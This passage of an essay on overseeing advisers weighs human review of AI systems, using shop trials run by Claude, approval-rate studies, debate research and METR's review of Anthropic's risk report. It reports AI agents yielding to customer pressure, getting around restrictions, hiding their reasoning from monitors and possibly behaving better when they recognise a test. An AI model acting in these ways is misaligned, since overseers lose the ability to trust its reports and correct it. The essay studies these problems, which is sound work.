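A loss limit stops trading automatically when losses reach a set amount. This works for a fund, which knows its losses at any moment. But a company that buys homes to resell, and counts losses only when it sells them, would reach a $20 million limit on day 100 with another $180 million in losses still to come. It would do better to limit something it can measure immediately, such as the total amount added to analysts' prices or the number of unsold houses. Article 14's "stop" button doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to know when to press it.

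The evidence on limits from August 2007 is mixed. A fund that closed its positions in midweek avoided further losses but missed Friday's rebound. A limit that stops a company from buying homes is less dangerous, because the company doesn't have to sell anything. If the alarm is false, the company misses some purchases but doesn't lock in a loss.

All these controls can fail if the person who sees the warning has a purchase target to meet. She can explain away the log, end the hold-out early or raise the limit. A reviewer who reports to someone without that target has less reason to do so, and can also look at the analysts' complaints together instead of one at a time.

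A separate reporting line would not produce any new information about prices, so it might help immediately or not at all. The evidence for it comes from individual cases. AXA Rosenberg's London team had a separate line and still waited months for an answer, and no one has shown how much the SEC's later changes to the firm's reporting lines mattered.

If the company blames a reviewer for every loss he lets through but never for a good purchase he prevents, he will block purchases at the slightest doubt. To judge him fairly, the company would have to let a random sample of the purchases he objects to go ahead and see how they turn out.

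## What changes when the adviser is an AI more capable than its overseers

When a house sells, the price settles most arguments about what it was worth. Companies now ask general AI systems for advice on investments and strategy as well as prices, and many of those questions never get such a clear answer. Unlike a pricing model, a general AI system also gives reasons for its advice, and people can argue with it. There is still little evidence on how well people oversee these systems, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

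### A shopkeeper that gave way too easily

In spring 2025, Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat, while people from the AI testing company Andon Labs filled the fridge. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money. Claude quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold some at a loss. It charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero that staff could get free from a fridge next to the shop. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, but Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.

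Customers also talked Claude into discount codes and free goods. One of them pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Zillow's analysts couldn't get an overlay removed however good their reasons were, whereas almost anyone could get a price changed in this shop, including buyers who simply wanted to pay less.

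Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a trial in which newer versions of Claude ran a shop with better tools and a supervisor, another AI agent acting as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. Discounts fell by about 80% after the supervisor arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite this supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

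A simple procedure helped more. Anthropic told Claude to look up costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and Claude's prices became higher and more realistic.

Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs has since opened shops and cafés where AI agents make all the decisions and people do the physical work. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a newspaper's account of one shop that was losing money fast. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI's computing bill matched or exceeded the café's takings. A café with so few customers would probably lose money under a human owner too, so these results are weak evidence of how well the AI sets prices.

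Another Anthropic experiment is more informative about prices because it varied the adviser and kept the goods the same. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them and could not step in. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared a strong version of Claude with a weaker one across parallel runs of the market. For the same item, the strong version got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The strong version sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker version sold it to the same buyer for $38.

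The employees barely noticed the difference between the strong and weak versions. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated the strong version's deals 4.05 and the weak one's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the strong version in one mixed run and the weak version in another, 17 preferred the strong one's results and 11 preferred the weak one's, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either. The stakes were small and the volunteers all worked for Anthropic, but someone who can't tell a good adviser from a worse one after seeing the results has little basis for deciding when to overrule one.

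### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for the user's approval before each action. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of these requests. In an Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

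These users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which may well be a better use of their attention. According to the study, some may only have been changing a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also probably those who trusted the agent most to begin with. Programmers can often run the code to see whether it works, which someone taking investment advice can't do.

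Investment firms have started using similar agents. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Man Group, a British fund manager, had a system called AlphaGPT that proposes trading signals, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. The firm's investment committee had approved several dozen of its signals. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, estimated that Claude had raised its productivity by about 20%. That figure is a customer's testimonial about time saved, not a measure of whether the fund's decisions improved. No fund seems to have published a comparison of what its agents recommended with what its managers would have chosen, or reported how often its committee rejects an agent's proposals.

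An approval rate of 93% could mean that users aren't paying attention. It could also mean that they object too often, if the agent is wrong less than 7% of the time. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how often the agent makes mistakes and how good users are at finding them.

### Why a good reviewer looks like a bad one

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer objects to 80 of the wrong ones and to 5% of the sound ones, which comes to 4,995. Only 80 of her 5,075 objections, or 1.6%, are right.

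The reviewer is quite good, judging 95% of sound recommendations and 80% of unsound ones correctly. But sound recommendations are so much more common that most of her rejections are mistaken. If the AI improves while her skill stays the same, an even larger share of her rejections will be mistaken.

| How often the AI is wrong | Share of her objections that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
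| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |

A manager who looks into the employee's first 50 objections has a 45% chance of finding that every one was mistaken. After that he will probably stop looking into them, or ask her to raise fewer. An employee who expects a mistaken objection to hurt her reputation also keeps quiet unless she is very sure. The company then loses her 80 correct objections along with the false alarms. For half her objections to be right, she would have to object to no more than about 1 in 1,250 sound recommendations, and few people can judge difficult questions that reliably.

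But an objection that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose blocking a sound recommendation costs the company $1,000. The table compares three policies. Under the third, a colleague spends $200 worth of time on each objection and upholds 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The costs cover all 100,000 recommendations but exclude the reviewer's salary.

| Cost of one error | Ignore all objections | Act on all objections | Investigate each objection |
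|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2.0 million | $5.4 million | $1.8 million |
| $100,000 | $10.0 million | $7.0 million | $4.1 million |
| $1 million | $100.0 million | $25.0 million | $29.3 million |

Always obeying the reviewer is better than ignoring her if an error costs more than about 62 times as much as a blocked recommendation. If an error costs $1 million, the company should act on every objection without having the colleague investigate first, because the colleague would dismiss eight of the 80 correct objections.

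The company also has to know what an error costs, and it will usually guess from the errors it has seen. Suppose 99 of the 100 errors cost $20,000 each and one costs $50 million. A manager who has seen a dozen errors has most likely seen only small ones, so the first row looks right to him, and in that row ignoring the reviewer costs barely more than investigating. But the average error costs about $520,000, and either acting on objections or investigating them would cut the company's expected losses by about 70%. This assumes the reviewer is as likely to catch the huge error as a small one, which may be optimistic if the error is huge because nobody has seen anything like it.

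Investigation also greatly improves her reputation. Among the objections her colleague upholds, 22% are right, and a manager who receives only the upheld objections might keep reading them.

### The case for deferring

If an adviser is wrong once in 1,000 times, almost anyone who overrules it on instinct will make things worse. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made things worse this way even with a much weaker AI. The calculation above gives a similar result, since the reviewer blocks 62 sound recommendations for every error she stops.

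Checking also takes time. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude, controlling a robot dog without human help, completed a set of tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest team of people, who weren't robotics experts, had managed less than a year before. If a job takes a team 20 hours and an AI one hour, and a reviewer needs four hours to check the AI's work, then checking takes up 80% of the five-hour total.

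The same experiment shows how quickly a reasonable doubt about an AI can become outdated. In August 2025 the best Claude model couldn't do these tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Anyone who learned then to step in at the connection stage would have been getting in the way by June 2026. An analyst who learns where a pricing model goes wrong can usually rely on that knowledge for longer.

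### The case against, and some replies

All of this depends on knowing that the adviser is right 999 times in 1,000, and a company may never find out how often an adviser is right about strategy. Suppose a good adviser's major recommendations succeed 60% of the time and a useless one's succeed 50%. A company would need the results of about 150 decisions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. At four decisions a year, that would take nearly 40 years, and the AI's developer will have replaced the model many times by then.

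Companies have always chosen strategies with hardly any feedback, and their directors are no easier to score than an AI, as someone who favours deferring can fairly point out. Companies can at least test the AI on thousands of past or invented problems with known answers, far more than any director would agree to work through. But a good score on those problems is only indirect evidence of how well the AI handles problems without known answers. For example, GPT-4 helped consultants with one kind of task and misled them on another.

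An AI can also make a wrong answer convincing, as GPT-4 did in the consultants' reports. It can give a page of plausible reasons for a bad estimate and then answer an analyst's objections. Colleagues can be persuasive too, but the analyst can often judge their competence by how they argue, which is harder to do with a fluent AI.

Another risk arises when many companies use the same adviser. After the first shop trial, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons and set off wider failures. If ten firms use ten unrelated advisers, each wrong once in 1,000 times, the chance that all ten make the same mistake at once is practically zero. If they all use one model and ask it the same question, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Each firm's average loss is the same either way, so no single firm has much reason to avoid the shared model. In August 2007, quant funds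 with similar positions suffered heavy losses when many of them had to sell at the same time.

Human experts also copy one another, and firms could deliberately use different models. Using different models would help only if they make different mistakes, which a firm can't easily check in advance.

The last objection is that a general AI, unlike an ordinary pricing model, may work towards something other than what its user wants. Anthropic suspects that the shopkeeper made many of its bad decisions because its training to be helpful led it to treat customers like friends it wanted to please. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude getting around restrictions and taking other steps that its users had not intended. The company said these cases had minimal real-world effects.

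Companies already deal with people whose aims differ from theirs, such as Barr Rosenberg and the car dealers. An AI doesn't collect a bonus, which removes one common reason for the difference. But the threat of a fine or an industry ban influences people, and nobody has shown that such threats work on a model.

Different aims would also change how many errors get through, because the errors would no longer be random. If an adviser's harmful recommendations tend to be those that look most ordinary, the reviewer might miss 80 out of 100 instead of 20, and she couldn't tell this from her results on honest mistakes. Reading the model's reasoning could help, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that models are solving more hard problems without any visible reasoning. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that developers should not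 sacrifice scrutiny for greater ability.

The case for deferring seems clearly stronger for frequent decisions with quick results, such as the price of a coat, because the company can measure the error rate and the worst mistake probably costs little. The case against is stronger when a decision is rare and hard to undo. A company that defers on such a decision is relying on the adviser's record on other questions.

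### Ways to help a weaker judge

Some researchers have tried to help a person judge an AI's answers without making her more knowledgeable. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to win debates in which they argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that telling the truth would be the winning strategy.

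Debate could work because the judge doesn't have to check a whole argument. Suppose an AI recommends buying a rival company, and its case has 1,024 steps. The opponent says the conclusion is wrong and picks the half of the argument that contains the mistake. They keep halving the disputed part this way until, after ten rounds, one step is left. If that step is the rival's sales in Spain last year, for example, the judge only has to look up that number.

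Debate has done fairly well in experiments where the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate the answers to questions about a story the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, and 60% without help. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Judges who heard two opposing AI advisers were about 10% more accurate than those who heard only one.

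Oversight is less reliable when the gap in ability is large. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, where Elo ratings measure skill, a player with that advantage would expect to score about ten points out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 52% in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code. The rate fell further as the gap grew.

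The opponent may also detect that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Their proof that honesty can win assumes that small errors in those estimates don't overturn the conclusion, which may not be true of a business plan.

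In AI-assisted critique, one model lists the faults in another's work, and a person decides which are real. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Models found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

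The reviewer needs that kind of improvement. If an AI critic helped her wrongly object to only 0.5% of correct recommendations instead of 5%, while she still caught 80% of the errors, 14% of her objections would be right instead of 1.6%. Her objections would also be easier to investigate if the critic pointed to specific faults.

Both methods are weaker if the critic shares the adviser's blind spots. Suppose an AI critic catches 80% of an adviser's errors when the two share no blind spots. If half of the adviser's errors come from gaps that both models have, the critic catches only 40%. In the onion case, two agents running on the same model could have debated the right price per pound at length, and neither would have mentioned the law. The employee who did mention it was no better at pricing onions than the agents were, but happened to know about the law.

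### An outside review of Anthropic's own judgement

AI developers also have to decide how far to trust their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Its argument combines eight claims, including that Claude is unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is an awkward form of AI-assisted critique because Claude is the model being assessed.

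A resale settles an argument about a house's value, but a year without a catastrophe does little to settle an argument about how likely one is. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 0.1% a year and another at 2%. After a year without a catastrophe, someone who had found both equally believable should favour the first expert by only 50.5% to 49.5%. Outsiders therefore have to judge the experts' reasoning.

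METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

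The distinction matters because good safeguards might keep working as a model improves, whereas its limits stop being a reason to think it safe once it outgrows them. If a bank's managers were told that a pricing model was safe only because they had so far used it for small loans, they would know what to check before making bigger ones.

By the bank regulators' standard of effective challenge, METR is plainly competent, but its independence and standing are less certain. Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR said none of its conclusions changed. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of its own employees, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them.

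Gyges had already argued in September that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back, and its people are too close to the company (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Outside testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

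Two further METR documents from November partly support each side. The reviewers had much more access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might by then have passed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR was free to say so and to describe in general terms what was missing. Readers can therefore learn that there was a disagreement, but can't judge who was right.

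Gyges seems right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, which makes it a weak substitute for a regulator. But METR is still better placed than the insiders at AXA Rosenberg, who couldn't tell their own chief executive about an error. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of an earlier risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This suggests METR has some influence, though a changed model or a delayed release would be stronger evidence than a revised document.

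### Where the comparison with pricing models breaks down

A company can take a weighted average of an analyst's price and a model's price, and the result is often better than either. It can't do that with most strategic advice, because half an acquisition or half a factory is usually worse than a whole one or none. The company has to choose one recommendation, so it matters more who makes the final decision.

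Staff can also tell a general AI what they notice. An analyst who smells damp has to overrule a pricing model or let the mistake stand, but she can tell a general AI about the damp, and it can ask how bad the problem is and allow for repair costs. This could make many overrides unnecessary. However, the seller can also give the AI information, and the shopkeeper trials suggest that a model may accept whatever people tell it. Someone has to control who may give the AI information and check whether it is true.

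An AI agent that can send emails, sign contracts and run software can also do more kinds of damage than a pricing model. A pricing model can be wrong only about a price, so a company can cap its losses by limiting how many houses it buys. Even a strict spending limit would not prevent all the harm an agent could do.

Some differences make oversight easier. A company can ask an AI the same question 100 times, change one fact and see whether the answer changes, or hide which option the boss prefers. It couldn't do this with a human adviser, who would remember the earlier questions. It can also run two versions of an AI side by side, just as the AXA Rosenberg employee compared two versions of the Risk Model.

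Those tests assume that the adviser behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A pricing model does, because it cannot detect a test. One limitation Anthropic lists in its risk report is that Claude may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If an AI behaves better when it recognises a test, testing it more often will improve its record without making its advice safer.
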